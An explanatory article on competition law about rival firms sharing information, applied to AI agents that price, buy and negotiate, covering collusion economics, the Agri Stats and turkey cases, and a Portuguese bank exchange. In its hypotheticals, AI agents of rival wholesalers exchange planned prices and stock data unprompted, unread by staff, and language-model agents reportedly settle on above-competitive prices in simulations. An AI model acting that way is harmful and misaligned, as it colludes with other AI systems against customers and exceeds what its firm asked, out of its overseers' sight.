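# Antitrust law on information exchange, applied to AI agents that act for competing firms

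## How competition law treats rivals who share information, and how AI agents share it

Competition law (called antitrust law in the United States) forbids rival firms from fixing prices or dividing customers among themselves. It also limits what rivals may tell one another, since a firm that knows what its competitor will charge next week has less reason to undercut it. Lawyers call it information exchange when competitors pass commercially relevant information to each other, directly or through someone else. Courts and authorities developed the rules in cases about people who shared information through meetings, emails and trade association statistics. Firms are now handing some decisions that people used to make to AI business agents, which are software programs that use a language model to set prices, buy or negotiate for a firm with limited human involvement.

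Suppose two wholesalers sell flour to bakeries in the same city, and each has an AI agent set its prices. On Thursday, one agent tells the other that it will raise its price per sack from $20 to $22 on Monday. The other replies that it has a similar increase in mind. On Monday, both prices go up. Nobody at either firm told the agents to write to each other, and no human reads the messages.

A court would ask whether the 22-dollar price was already public on Thursday, how many other wholesalers the bakeries could turn to, and whether higher wheat costs would have pushed both prices up anyway. It would also ask questions that rarely come up when two sales managers talk, such as whether anyone at either firm had reason to expect the messages, what goal the firms had given the agents, and whether either firm could have blocked the channel. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries,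 has recommended that authorities consider whether a firm could reasonably have predicted or prevented what its algorithm did. Authorities may then have to examine design choices and oversight as well as evidence of intent. The recommendation is only policy advice, though, and the older legal tests start from what passed between the firms.

### The legal tests

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits a restraint of trade only if there is an agreement, meaning a joint commitment between independent parties. Two sales managers from competing firms who agree by phone not to sell flour below 22 dollars have made such a commitment, even if they never write it down.

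Often there is no record of such a phone call, and judges have to infer the commitment. A Japanese case in the OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026) is similar to the flour scene, but involves people. Senior executives of three shutter makers met on 5 March 2008 and told each other about rising steel costs and the prices they meant to charge. No written agreement was found, and the companies argued that the talk had been too abstract for a "meeting of minds", which Japanese law requires. The Tokyo High Court disagreed in 2023. It inferred a meeting of minds from the kind of information exchanged, the firms' existing bid-rigging relationship, and the closely aligned price rises of 10% that followed.

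European Union and UK law reach further. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and the Chapter I prohibition in the UK's Competition Act 1998 cover both agreements and concerted practices. In a concerted practice, firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, without reaching a full agreement. If one manager tells the other about Monday's price rise, and the other makes no promise but takes it into account when setting prices, that can be a concerted practice.

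Tacit collusion falls outside both. Two petrol stations across the road from each other each learn that the other matches any price cut within the hour, so neither cuts. Drivers may pay as much as they would to a cartel, but this is generally lawful because the stations have only watched and responded to each other. The flour messages would be easy to classify if managers had written them. Since nobody at either firm read them, an American plaintiff still has to show a commitment attributable to the two firms, and a European authority has to show that the firms knowingly cooperated.

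For firms that acted together to have broken the law, the restraint must also be harmful, and US courts have two ways of deciding whether it is. Under the per se rule, conduct such as price fixing is automatically illegal, so the two managers on the phone cannot defend themselves by showing that 22 dollars was a fair price. Under the rule of reason, a court weighs actual or likely effects, as it would if the wholesalers only swapped last quarter's sales figures. According to the OECD, the US Department of Justice generally assesses a standalone exchange under the rule of reason. An exchange is standalone when it is challenged as unlawful in itself, without proof of a price-fixing or market-sharing agreement. The same exchange can also be evidence of a price-fixing agreement, and the per se rule then applies to that agreement.

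The two European tests are similar to the American pair but not identical. A restriction by object is harmful enough by nature that the authority need not prove effects. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) applied this test to suppliers of nortriptyline, a prescription drug, because they had told each other about prices, volumes, the timing of supply and plans to enter the market. Even so, the CMA took the market into account, relying on the facts that the tablets were all alike, that firms competed mainly on price and that the market was highly concentrated. For a restriction by effect, the authority must show what the exchange did, or was capable of doing, to competition. Spain's authority tried to show this for cigarette makers who received one another's daily sales data through a wholesaler. It lost in court, partly because it had not shown how the market would have developed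 without the data.

### Why information matters to collusion

All these tests rest on an economic idea that the OECD traces to a 1964 work by the economist George Stigler. Rivals who want to keep prices high must reach an understanding, detect anyone who cheats on it, and punish the cheat. Each of these steps is hard without information about the other firms. For example, a wholesaler that loses orders from three bakeries cannot easily tell whether its rival has secretly cut the price or the bakeries are selling less bread. Starting a price war over a slump in bread sales would lose it money needlessly, while ignoring a real price cut would let the rival profit from cheating. The rival's sales figures would allow the wholesaler to tell which had happened.

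A small calculation shows how much the speed of detection counts. Two sellers each earn 50 a week while both keep to the high price. A seller that secretly undercuts takes the whole market and earns 100 a week until the other notices, after which a price war leaves both with nothing for good. Let *k* be the number of weeks to detection and *d* the weekly discount factor, so that a dollar next week is worth *d* dollars today. Keeping to the high price is worth

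50 + 50*d* + 50*d*² + … = 50 / (1 − *d*).

Cheating brings in 100 a week for *k* weeks and then stops, which is worth

100 × (1 − *d*^*k*) / (1 − *d*).

Collusion holds as long as the first sum is at least as large as the second. Cancel the common terms and the condition is that *d*^*k* must be at least 1/2. With *d* = 0.9, keeping to the high price is worth 500, and the outcome depends on the lag like this:

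| Weeks to detection (*k*) | *d*^*k* | Value of cheating | Does collusion hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 100 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.729 | 271 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.531 | 469 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.478 | 522 | No |

The exact cut-off depends on how patient the sellers are and how harsh the price war is. A discount factor of 0.9 a week describes very impatient sellers, and a pair with *d* = 0.99 could tolerate a lag of 68 weeks. The example also assumes the harshest price war, with zero profits forever. If the war left each seller a profit of 20 a week, sellers with *d* = 0.9 could tolerate a lag of only four weeks. In every case, a shorter lag leaves less to gain from cheating.

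Software that checks a rival's prices around the clock pushes *k* towards zero. According to the OECD, firms can now respond to information that is only minutes old, whereas older forms of exchange were periodic. If detection and response take one day, the cheating seller in the example gains about 15 before the price war starts and gives up 500. As *k* approaches zero, *d*^*k* approaches 1, and even quite impatient sellers have no reason to undercut. This holds even if the sellers never talk to each other, so monitoring makes lawful tacit collusion more stable as well as illegal cartels.

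However, it does nothing about prices that software cannot observe. If the bakeries bargain privately, the list price on the wholesaler's website is a poor guide to what anyone pays, and *k* stays long unless the sellers tell each other what they charge. Buyers' agents might even lengthen *k*. The OECD raises the possibility that these agents will search and negotiate one to one, in ways that make it harder for sellers to observe each other's offers. In such markets, a message from one seller's agent to another's would add the most to what sellers already know.

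Better information can raise prices even where no one alleges a cartel. A public initiative in Denmark, meant to help competition, published the prices that individual firms actually charged for ready-mixed concrete in three regions. Within a year, average prices of the reported grades had risen by 15 to 20%. The economists Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard concluded in a 1997 study, which the OECD summarises, that transparency had probably weakened price competition. Denmark later dropped the requirement. Taking information away does not always lower prices, though. When one Australian petrol retailer lost access to a price-sharing platform that its rivals kept using, margins rose, because a firm that could not see its rivals' prices was in effect committed to higher ones.

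### Which information is risky

The OECD singles out five features: what the information is about, how old it is, how often firms share it, how detailed it is, and whether it is really public. The message about Monday's flour price raises concern on four of them. It concerns price, which in most markets is what rivals would most like to align. It is about the future, so it removes uncertainty about a decision the rival has yet to take. It names one firm and one product, and customers have not seen it. Only its frequency counts in its favour, and that would change if the agents wrote every Thursday, since firms can use a regular exchange to monitor each other.

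Such material can be called competitively sensitive information, meaning non-public information, such as planned prices, that reduces a rival's uncertainty about what a firm will do. The harm from sharing it also depends on the market. The same message would do less harm among forty wholesalers than between two, and less for wedding cakes than for flour, which differs little from seller to seller. Stable demand and high barriers to entry increase the risk.

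Economists have become less comfortable with older rules of thumb that treated averages, old data and list prices as fairly safe to share. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in a model the OECD reports, show that even aggregate sales figures can support near-perfect collusion if each firm can work out from them what its rivals did. With two sellers, each simply subtracts its own sales from the total. Harrington and Ye (2019) find that firms can collude by coordinating list prices or surcharges even when every customer negotiates a different final price. Spector (2022) finds that self-reported sales figures can help firms collude even if nobody can check them when they are exchanged, provided reliable data arrive later, because the early reports let firms correct an imbalance in market shares without a price war. The flour agents' inability to verify what each other wrote would therefore be a weak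 defence.

Sharing information also has benefits. A firm that knows more about total demand can match its output to it, which means fewer shortages and smaller price spikes. A newcomer can use figures on industry capacity to decide whether to build a plant. Banks share data on risks because trouble at one can spread to others, and during the COVID-19 pandemic authorities set conditions under which rivals could cooperate temporarily to keep essential goods available. The case for disclosure is usually strongest when the information reaches customers, since it helps them compare offers. But these benefits rarely depend on detailed data about what a particular firm plans to do next. The two flour agents could learn all they need about the city's demand for bread from last year's totals across many wholesalers, without sharing their plans for Monday.

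### How business agents pass information

The simplest channel is a direct message, sent by email, chat or a purpose-built protocol. The best-known protocol is A2A (Agent-to-Agent), which Google launched in April 2025 and then donated to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Each agent has a "card" describing its capabilities. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, other agents read the card and delegate tasks to the agent without a human arranging the handover. The first stable version, released in March 2026, added signed cards so that agents can verify each other's identity. More than 150 organisations supported the standard by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), and companies in several industries were using it in production. Those uses include supply chains, which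 suggests that it carries more messages between buyers and sellers than between rivals, though the protocol works the same way for both.

Information can also travel through a tool or vendor that rivals share. The Department of Justice alleged this of RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords. AI agents add new shared vendors. Pactum, which sells agents that negotiate purchases, lists Walmart, Ahold Delhaize and Coupang among its customers in *Indirect procurement Run autonomously*, and claims more than 50 large enterprises in all. A vendor that serves several retailers does not necessarily mix their data. The models that agents run on also come from few suppliers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold more than 84% of the market for AI agents, according to *AI agents*, the summary by France's Autorité de la concurrence of a July 2026 opinion.

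A third way for rivals to share information is through a common trading partner. Procurement Magazine (2026) reports that Walmart uses Pactum's agents at scale to negotiate payment terms and discounts with suppliers. Human Progress' *Contract negotiation bots could soon be on both sides of the table* lists the shipping company Maersk as another user and gives an estimate that one bot can run 2,000 negotiations at once. Many of the firms these agents negotiate with compete with each other. When a buyer's agent tells one supplier what another has offered, it is bargaining as human buyers routinely do, but it is also passing one competitor's terms to another. An agent in thousands of negotiations has many chances to do this.

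Finally, agents read what firms publish. Web scraping has made posted prices almost free to collect, and language models can extract useful information about a rival from earnings calls, regulatory filings and trade press. A firm that knows its competitors' agents read everything it posts can use those posts to communicate with its competitors without contacting any of them directly.

How far firms let agents decide prices is less clear. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026), finds that businesses are deploying agents in customer service, sales workflows, software operations and internal processes. The CMA's post *AI and collusion* (March 2026) acknowledges that "the current reality may be modest" but notes a surge of interest and investment. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, full purchasing through an agent may not have been available in France by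 July. The evidence that agents negotiate with suppliers is much stronger than the evidence that they set prices on their own, and none of it shows rivals' agents writing to each other about prices.

### Ezrachi and Stucke's four scenarios

In the book *Virtual Competition* (2016) and an article the year after, law professors Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke described four ways algorithms could produce collusion. Theirs is the usual classification, and the CMA uses the same four categories under slightly different labels.

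In the *messenger* scenario, people agree to collude and software carries out the plan. Two British poster sellers on Amazon Marketplace agreed not to undercut each other and used pricing software to keep to the agreement. The CMA fined one of them, Trod, £163,371. In a similar American prosecution, David Topkins paid a $20,000 fine, according to a survey of enforcement by the law firm Bristows. The law applies easily here because the agreement was complete before the software ran.

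In a *hub-and-spoke* arrangement, competitors (the spokes) coordinate through a common supplier, customer or service provider (the hub). With algorithms, the hub is typically a pricing tool that collects confidential data from several rivals and recommends prices to them. UK law accepts that this kind of indirect exchange can be illegal. US courts also look for a rim, an understanding among the spokes themselves, before they treat the arrangement as a single horizontal conspiracy.

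In the *predictable agent* scenario, each firm adopts pricing software without contacting its rivals. The software follows a price leader and responds immediately to any price cut. Because these responses are easy to foresee, no firm cuts its prices. This is high-speed tacit collusion, so prohibitions that depend on an agreement or concerted practice may not cover it. In the UK, however, the CMA may be able to remedy harmful coordination through a market investigation without establishing that the firms had any understanding, tacit or explicit.

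In the *digital eye* scenario, a firm tells an advanced system to maximise profit, and the system learns by itself that coordinating with rivals is profitable. No one intended the coordination, and perhaps no one can see it. Agents built on language models have already settled on prices above the competitive level in simulated markets.

The flour agents do not fit neatly into any of the four categories. They sent each other plain statements of future prices, which would be strong evidence in a messenger case, but no person had agreed to anything, as in the digital eye category. When Ezrachi and Stucke wrote, software that learned to set prices did not hold conversations. Adam Cella, chief counsel to the antitrust subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that when algorithms nobody designed to collude "learn to collude and talk to each other",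 it becomes "a sticky situation for antitrust law and what is an agreement".

### Whether any authority has decided such a case

As of December 2026, no court or competition authority appears to have decided a case about agents that communicated on their own. *Antitrust Authorities Rethink Coordination for the Digital Age* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, said that no case had yet tested business practices involving decisions by agents. Since then authorities have mostly been gathering facts, according to Linklaters' *Antitrust enforcement in the age of AI* (July 2026). Stakeholders warned the French authority that collusion could arise if agents came to take part in price negotiations, but its opinion expressly leaves any future enforcement open. In September the head of India's competition authority, Ravneet Kaur, raised the possibility of autonomous coordination, but no enforcement action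 had followed when Patel (2026) wrote *India's antitrust chief warns of agentic AI competition risks*.

Lawsuits about AI pricing tools are more common. Californian consumers have filed a proposed class action against petrol station operators, including Walmart, Marathon Petroleum and BP, over a tool that allegedly inflated pump prices (PYMNTS, *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing*, 2026). A suit filed in October accuses McDonald's of using AI tools to fix menu prices (Claims Journal, *AI Pricing Lawsuit Against McDonald's Raises New Antitrust Questions*, 2026). The allegations in both cases are so far unproven.

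There is also no settled rule that makes a firm responsible for its agent's messages to a rival. The clearest official statement is in the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, which makes a business responsible for its agent's actions just as it is for an employee's, even if someone else supplied the agent. Bristows cites this statement in advice on competition law, but it concerns the treatment of consumers and does not settle when a message between two agents counts as contact between competitors.

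The nearest official action came from Denmark and concerned a shared tool. Visma Dinero, an accounting software company, built an AI assistant that compared each customer's accounts with averages for other customers in the same trade and region. In a LinkedIn post, its chief executive gave the example of a Copenhagen carpenter who charged 10% less than the local average. The assistant would advise the carpenter to consider raising prices. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority says in *Visma Dinero's AI Assistant Had Potential to Harm Competition in Multiple Markets* (2026) that it noticed the marketing in May 2025 and raided the company in June, while only selected users were testing the feature. Dinero switched off the benchmarking during the raid and later dropped that version. The authority told the company that the assistant might break the law, but did not find that it had. It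 also warned that firms using such a tool could themselves be liable, even if they saw only an average of their rivals' data.

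## Agri Stats and when sharing data is itself unlawful in the United States

Agri Stats, a company in Fort Wayne, Indiana, spent decades selling American meat processors the kind of comparison that Dinero's assistant offered Danish tradespeople, but in far more detail and without AI. The Justice Department sued it in September 2023, and six states joined. They challenged the data sharing on its own, which federal enforcers have rarely done, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation*. Section 1 still requires an agreement, but an agreement to exchange information is enough. The court must then decide whether the exchange unreasonably restrains trade.

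### What Agri Stats sold

The government's complaint, reprinted in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), describes how the business worked. A processor that signed up gave Agri Stats a direct download of its ledgers, and a specialist spent two to three weeks matching the firm's accounts to Agri Stats' categories. After that, the data arrived with little effort. It covered the price, quantity and customer for every sale, along with feed costs, wages and the number of chicks on breeding farms. Agri Stats audited the figures, converted them to common measures and sent them back in "books" hundreds of pages long. The weekly chicken sales report usually came out on a Thursday and covered the previous week.

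One line in such a report covered chilled, marinated chicken drumsticks in jumbo tray packs. It showed a processor that it had made about 19% of that week's national sales, that its price was the seventh highest among eight sellers, and how much revenue it had given up by charging less than the average. A seller in that position could raise its price with little fear of losing customers, since six of its seven rivals already charged more. Agri Stats' account managers met processors to point out such "opportunities", advice that an executive at Smithfield, a pork producer, summed up as "Just raise your price." One employee often advised several competitors at once.

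The production reports let processors look further ahead. Breeder hens start to lay about six months after a farm takes them in as chicks, so a processor that wanted to expand had to buy extra chicks that far in advance, and its rivals could see the increase in the reports. In 2009 the chief executive of Sanderson Farms assured investors that the company would hold production steady, because Agri Stats' information showed that nobody else was planning to "ramp up".

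Agri Stats sold its reports only to processors that handed over complete data for all their plants. It turned away supermarkets, restaurants, farmers and workers. When a supermarket negotiated with a processor over drumsticks, only the processor knew that its price was low for the industry.

### Whether the reports raised prices

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), which explains the settlement to the court, describes the findings of economist Marc Rysman, the government's expert. In a competitive market, unusually low prices should rise about as often as unusually high ones fall. Rysman found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise the price of a product that looked cheap in the reports as to cut the price of one that looked expensive.

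Agri Stats had also stopped its pork and turkey reports in late 2019, in response to private lawsuits, so Rysman could compare prices before and after. Allowing for other influences, Rysman estimated that pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6% after the reports stopped. Bacon prices rose by more than 20% after Agri Stats began reporting on bacon, and fell by about 8.6% after it stopped.

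These are one side's estimates, and nobody tested them at trial. Processors being sued had other reasons to behave cautiously in 2019, and the pandemic disrupted meat markets a few months later. The bacon figures are useful because they cover both the start and the end of a programme, although the rise was more than twice as large as the fall.

Agri Stats denied that its reports did harm. It argued that the government had no empirical evidence of market-wide price increases or output cuts, that the reports did not disclose actual prices or production volumes, and that they resembled ordinary benchmarking studies, which help firms cut costs. According to Farm Policy News' *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing* (2026), Agri Stats' president, Eric Scholer, said the reports had helped chicken producers expand. Judge John Tunheim refused to end the case early, finding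 on 24 February 2026 that "numerous issues of material fact" were still open, according to Vasant's *Agri Stats must face May 4 trial in DOJ antitrust suit* (2026). The parties settled in May, shortly before trial.

### What the settlement requires

The settlement is a proposed consent decree, a court order that settles a government case on agreed terms without an admission of liability. Agri Stats must stop selling its sales reports and stop advising processors on prices. It may still report costs, output and other non-price data, under four main limits.

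- **Age.** Data must be at least 45 days old on average. Data that reflect production decisions, such as purchases of breeder chicks, must concern decisions made at least 90 days earlier.
- **Aggregation.** With narrow exceptions, Agri Stats may publish only totals, averages and averages by quartile. When a report covers at least half of US sales in its segment, each total or average must draw on at least three processors, none of which supplies more than 70% of the data. Agri Stats may not name the participants, state how many there are or rank them.
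- **Access.** Anyone in the United States may buy most of the reports, without contributing data, for no more than the average price that a single-plant processor pays.
- **Monitoring.** A monitor whom the Justice Department selects and Agri Stats pays will check compliance for up to seven years. The decree itself lasts ten, though the government can ask the court to end it after seven.

The decree's age limit rules out the data in Agri Stats' weekly reports, which was 6 to 13 days old, but changes little for the monthly reports, which already used data 30 to 60 days old. Under the decree, February's figures can go out on 1 April, when they are between 32 and 59 days old. The important changes to the monthly reports are that they can no longer include individual plants' figures and that buyers can purchase them.

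The settlement lets Agri Stats' subsidiary, Express Markets, keep publishing chicken prices. The Justice Department explained that these reports are less detailed and were already on sale to everyone. Express Markets can add a price category only if it includes at least five producers, none with more than half of sales, and three customers that are not meat processors have requested it. Lee Hepner, a critic of the deal, says in Agri-Pulse's *Proposed settlement would limit Agri Stats reporting* that processors now have an incentive to get around it by sharing more data publicly. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* objects to the decision to settle at all, and notes that the participants made more than 90% of the country's chicken and turkey sales and 80% of its pork sales.

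As of early December 2026, there are no reports that the court has approved the decree. The public had 60 days from 5 June to comment, after which the judge must decide whether the terms are in the public interest. An interim order has required Agri Stats to follow the terms since 18 May. The approval reported on 1 September was for a separate, no-cash settlement with chicken consumers (Vickers, 2026, *US judge approves Agri Stats settlement, finds value in behavioral changes*).

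### From lumber to oil company salaries

Because Agri Stats settled, the court did not rule on whether its reports broke the law. Courts still rely on a line of cases that began with one about hardwood manufacturers.

In *American Column and Lumber* (1921), 365 hardwood producers with about a third of national output sent their trade association daily sales reports with copies of invoices. The association sent back details of individual transactions, including buyers' names. It also held regular meetings and asked members how much they expected to produce, while its manager of statistics wrote to them warning against overproduction. Prices rose steeply. The Supreme Court held the arrangement illegal, reasoning that real competitors do not give each other detailed accounts of their business.

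Four years later, in *Maple Flooring*, the Court approved a scheme that looked similar. Flooring makers with about 70% of the market pooled figures on average costs, stocks and past prices. But the association's summaries concerned completed sales, did not identify any member's transactions, and also went to the trade press and government departments. The members met, but the government did not show that they discussed future prices. The Court concluded that the members were sharing information about their industry, and it saw no sign of an agreement on price or output.

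In *Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes in the south-eastern United States occasionally asked each other what they had last charged or quoted a particular customer, with no trade association or reports involved. A firm that answered expected the same in return. The Supreme Court held that this expectation was enough to make the exchange concerted action. It also found harm, even though prices were falling and new firms were entering, because 18 sellers had 90% of the market, their boxes were much alike, and customers did not buy more boxes when prices dropped. A firm that knew a rival's quote tended to match it because it had little to gain from a price cut.

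In *Gypsum* (1978), plasterboard makers telephoned one another to check whether a rival had really offered a customer a lower price. They argued that they needed to know because the law on price discrimination let them match a competitor's offer in good faith. The Court rejected that argument but upheld the reversal of their criminal convictions, because the jury had not been properly told to consider intent. The ruling's lasting principle is that exchanging price data is not illegal per se, because it sometimes makes markets more competitive. Legality depends mainly on the structure of the industry and the nature of the information, and exchanging current prices carries the greatest risk.

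*Todd v. Exxon* (2001) gives the fullest statement of the test. Fourteen oil and petrochemical companies, which employed 80 to 90% of the relevant professional staff, allegedly shared current and planned salaries through surveys and a consultant. A lower court dismissed the claim, but the federal appeals court in New York revived it in an opinion by future Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor. The companies argued that their jobs differed too much to compare, but the court answered that they had gone to great lengths to match one firm's jobs with another's. Agri Stats similarly matched drumsticks across producers, and a language model can match products across almost any pair of catalogues.

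After *Todd*, a court applying the rule of reason looks at how many firms there are, how similar their products are and how strongly demand responds to price. It also considers whether the data are past, current or future, whether they reveal individual firms or transactions, and whether customers can see them too. It counts against the firms if they meet to discuss the data. The Justice Department also considers how reliable the data are, since firms act with more confidence on data that a third party has audited. European law is stricter and can condemn some exchanges without proof of their effects.

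### The potato and turkey filings

In early 2026 the Justice Department filed statements of interest in two private lawsuits to explain how it interprets these cases. It took no position on who should win either lawsuit. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) summarises both statements.

The plaintiffs in the frozen potato case say that producers sent weekly sales data to PotatoTrack, a benchmarking service run by the research firm Circana. The Justice Department argued that competitors can engage in concerted action by sharing information, each expecting to receive some in return, even if it passes through a third party. This argument applies the *Container* rule to a data service. The department also argued that sharing data can cause harm even when the data are old and aggregated.

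In the turkey case, buyers accused processors of using Agri Stats to support cuts in supply. The defendants argued that the buyers needed evidence that individual firms' data had changed hands and a before-and-after statistical analysis showing that prices had risen across the market. The department rejected both points. A plaintiff can prove harm directly, through actual effects on prices or output, or indirectly, by showing that the firms have market power and that the exchange is likely to reduce competition. Requiring the statistical analysis would rule out indirect proof. In both filings, the department said that information exchanges get no special presumption of legality.

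Judge Sunil Harjani saw "no need" for the turkey defendants to respond to the Justice Department's intervention, according to *Turkey Cos. Denied Response To DOJ Price-Fix Intervention* (Koenig, 2026). On 7 July he granted summary judgment to all five processors that had moved for it on the standalone exchange claims, so those claims never reached a jury. He found no evidence that the processors had used the reports as the buyers alleged, to police supply cuts or find prices to raise, according to *Federal Judge Rules On Summary Judgment* (A&O Shearman, 2026). He also thought aggregated data from a third party was closer to the exchanges that courts had upheld.

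Claims of an outright conspiracy to cut supply survived against three of the five defendants in *In re Turkey Antitrust Litigation* (N.D. Ill. 2026). Judge Harjani found no witness or document that proved an agreement, but he did find emails between competitors about supply cuts. The claims failed against Perdue and Foster Farms because the evidence of direct communication was too weak, so writing to competitors carried more legal risk than reading the same reports.

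No jury has heard the direct purchasers' case. The judge struck their October trial date after the last settlements (Law360, *Ill. Judge OKs Direct Buyers' Last Turkey Deals, Striking Trial*). Settlements worth about $90 million received final approval in November (PYMNTS, *Turkey Buyers Secure Final Approval of $90M Price-Fixing Settlements*, 2026). Some other buyers may still take claims against Tyson and another company to trial.

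Judge Tunheim let the government's information-exchange claim against Agri Stats go to trial, while Judge Harjani dismissed the buyers' version and let only their conspiracy claim proceed. Neither ruling binds other courts, and the department's filings are arguments without the force of law. But the turkey decision suggests that an exchange claim may fail if plaintiffs can show what data rivals received but not how they used it.

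### The end of the safe harbours

Firms once had simpler guidance in the 1990s policy statements on health care, which described a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and wages. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, at least five providers had to contribute to each statistic, and no provider could account for more than 25% of it. Lawyers in other industries treated these numbers as a rule of thumb.

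The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share federal antitrust enforcement, withdrew the statements in 2023. The department called them "overly permissive" on information sharing. In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. They said the guidelines omitted important case law and did not address technologies such as AI and algorithmic pricing. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented, complaining that the decision had left businesses "in the dark".

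The Agri Stats decree is looser than the withdrawn safety zone in some respects. It accepts data half as old, requires three contributors instead of five, and lets one contributor supply up to 70% of the data instead of 25%. But it also bans Agri Stats' sales reports, gives buyers access to most of the other reports, and adds a monitor. The decree protects no other firm, and a company that copied its thresholds would be sharing data that the old guidance did not cover.

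In February 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into new collaboration guidelines and asked about data sharing and algorithmic pricing. They had issued no replacement by 29 May, when Reuters' *Recent DOJ settlements, statements provide guidance to manage information sharing antitrust risk* (2026) appeared. Companies therefore have to rely on the cases, the filings, and the Agri Stats and RealPage settlements.

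### Why averages and totals can still support collusion

The turkey defendants and the old safety zone both relied on data being aggregated, on the theory that a cartel cannot punish a cheat it cannot identify. But in Awaya and Krishna's model, industry totals can let firms tell a secret price cut from a slump in demand, and so sustain near-perfect collusion.

A simple example gives the intuition. Three wholesalers normally sell 100 sacks of flour each. One week, wholesaler B sells only 80.

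| | B's sales | Total sales | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal week | 100 | 300 | 33% |
| Slump in demand | 80 | 240 | 33% |
| Secret price cut by a rival | 80 | 300 | 27% |

B's own books look the same in the second and third cases. B can use the total to tell them apart, because a slump shrinks everyone's sales while a price cut moves sales from one firm to another. B still does not know which of its two rivals cheated, but it does not need to. If any unexplained loss of share sets off a price war, the cheat suffers along with everyone else, so each firm has a reason not to cheat.

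Sometimes B can also identify which firm cheated. The Agri Stats decree would allow a total made up of figures from three processors with shares of 70%, 20% and 10%. When the 20% firm subtracts its own figure from that total, the largest firm accounts for seven-eighths of the remainder.

Delay weakens this kind of monitoring but may not stop it. A firm that starts cheating on 1 February has about eight and a half weeks before February's totals appear on 1 April. In the two-seller model from the previous section, collusion needs *d*^*k* to be at least 0.5. With this delay, it is about 0.41 for sellers with a weekly discount factor of 0.9, which is too low, and about 0.92 for sellers with a factor of 0.99, which is easily enough. Most businesses are more patient than even the second pair, who value a dollar a year from now at 59 cents.

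The model shows that collusion could last, but not that firms would begin it. Real market shares also move for innocent reasons, such as a lost contract or a broken oven at a large bakery. Whether aggregate data are dangerous depends on what a recipient can work out from them, given how many firms there are and what else it knows. With forty wholesalers, one that cheated and gained 40 sacks would take about one from each rival, too few to notice. Software that combines a total with rivals' filings and web pages can probably work out more than a sales manager could.

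### Two agents that trade cost and stock data

Suppose now that the agents of the two flour wholesalers never mention prices. Every week each sends the other its firm's costs per sack and the amount of flour in its warehouse, though no one told them to. Each forecasts better with the other's figures, and each has found that the other stops sending them when it gets none in return.

The last detail matters most for proving concerted action. In *Container*, firms gave information because they expected to receive it, and these agents do the same. The Justice Department's potato filing also fits the agents, although both sources concern companies that knew about the exchanges. A plaintiff would have to connect the arrangement to the two wholesalers. That would be much easier if a manager had designed the exchange, or had read about it in a weekly summary and let it run, than if both firms had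 good reason to be surprised.

The agents share costs and stock levels, which is less incriminating than sharing a price list. The flooring makers lawfully pooled the same kinds of data in 1925. But they published summaries that hid each member's transactions, while each agent here receives one named rival's current figures, and the bakeries receive nothing. Stock levels also give some indication of next week's prices. A wholesaler with a full warehouse of ageing flour will probably discount soon, and one whose rival is nearly sold out has no need to. The figures come directly from company systems, so they may be fairly reliable even without an auditor.

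If the two wholesalers supply most of the city, the plaintiff has a good argument that the exchange is likely to harm competition, even without a statistical study of prices. That argument is weak if bakeries can easily buy from thirty other wholesalers. The two wholesalers could reply that the data reduce waste and shortages, and the court would ask whether they needed such recent figures from a single rival to do that.

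After the turkey ruling, much would also depend on whether the data affected what the firms did. An exchange that only helped each agent schedule its lorries would be hard to condemn, but the plaintiff's case would be much stronger if the agents raised prices or skipped discounts whenever the rival's stocks ran low. If price rises closely followed the messages, the plaintiff could also offer that pattern as evidence of a price-fixing agreement.

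This question may be easier to answer for agents than it was for turkey processors, whose reasons a court had to infer from old emails. If the wholesalers have kept the agents' logs and the same version of the model, an expert could rerun past pricing decisions with the rival's figures removed. Each decision would need many runs because language models can give different answers to the same prompt. A consistent gap between the two sets of prices would be direct evidence that the agents had used the data to set prices, though the plaintiff would still have to show harm to competition in the market as a whole.

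## The Portuguese banks, the Norwegian grocers and the European rule on exchanges

The turkey buyers lost their exchange claims because the judge saw no evidence that processors had used the Agri Stats reports as the buyers alleged. A European authority can sometimes win without proving that anyone used the information or that customers paid more. That depends heavily on whether the firms told each other their plans or only what they were already doing.

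### What the Portuguese banks exchanged

Between 2002 and 2013, fourteen banks in Portugal sent each other monthly information about home loans, consumer credit and corporate lending. The group included the country's six largest banks, which held 83% of its banking assets. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The exchange of information over a period of more than ten years* (2024), the banks shared their credit spreads, the gap between the rate a borrower pays and the rate at which the bank itself can borrow. They also shared the risk variables they used to set a spread for each type of customer. Each bank also told the others how much it had lent the month before, with a detailed breakdown that was not available elsewhere.

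Some of the messages were about plans. Público's *Bancos agiam em circuito fechado* (2024) describes a bank employee who asked a counterpart at a mutual savings bank whether it would charge certain fees on loans. Two days later the counterpart described the savings bank's plans. The next day the first employee disclosed the position of another large bank, BCP, asked about spreads, and suggested continuing by phone.

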